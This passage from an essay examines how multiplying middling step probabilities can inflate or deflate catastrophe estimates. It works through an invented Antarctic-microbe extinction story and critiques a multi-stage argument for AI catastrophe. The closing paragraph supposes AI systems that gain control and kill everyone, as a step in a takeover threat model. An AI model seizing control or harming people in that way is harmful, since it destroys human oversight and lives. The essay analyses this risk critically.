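### What middling numbers do to a floor

If people underestimate the probability of every stage, multiplying their estimates gives a floor that is too low. Someone defending a one-percent floor could therefore welcome the multiple-stage objection, because it would mean the floor is conservative.

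But a preference for middling numbers can also raise the total. It pulls the total towards a value that depends on the number of steps, such as the 1.6 percent for six steps. An estimate of 1.6 percent is far too low if the real risk is 30 percent, as Lifland thought, but about 1,600 times too high if the real risk is one in 100,000.

Four steps at 0.3 make the danger clearer:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 percent

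0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0000008, or about 0.00008 percent

If 0.03 is correct for every step, each input in the first line is ten times too high, but the total is ten thousand times too high. One bad input matters less but can still change the conclusion. If 0.3 is right for three of the steps and the fourth should be 0.03, the total is 0.08 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

Many people would hesitate to give only 3 percent to a step they can easily imagine, and 30 percent already sounds sceptical. The sharp fall in the college graduates' estimates after they saw example odds suggests how strong this reluctance can be. A person who knew nothing about the subject could also easily arrive at a total of about one percent. Four steps at 30 percent each, or six or seven at 50 percent, multiply to between 0.8 and 1.6 percent.

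An invented catastrophe shows how little modest numbers prove by themselves. Suppose someone argues that drilling in Antarctica will cause human extinction. This century, scientists bring up unknown microbes from a lake beneath the ice (0.9). One of the microbes can infect people (0.3). It spreads around the world before anyone contains it (0.3). No treatment or quarantine stops it (0.4), and it kills everyone, including people in remote places (0.4). The total is:

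0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percent

That is slightly more than the total in the opening AI example, and four of the five steps are each unlikely even if the earlier ones happen. But the 0.3 for infection is unsupported. These microbes live in cold, dark water without human hosts, and most microbes that people encounter every day cause no disease. If a biologist put that step at one in 10,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would fall to about one in 230,000.

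Anyone who accepts the original 1.3 percent also has to accept it for similar stories about meteorites, deep-sea mining or a new food additive. With 100 independent stories at 1.3 percent each, the chance that at least one comes true is 73 percent. That is implausibly high, so most of the stories must have much lower probabilities, even if each step sounds reasonable.

Unlike the microbe story, the AI argument is supported by evidence, but mostly in its earlier steps. Someone who assigns 0.3 to the claim that AI systems in control would kill everyone could be doing so out of the same reluctance to give a small number that led to the 0.3 for the microbe.
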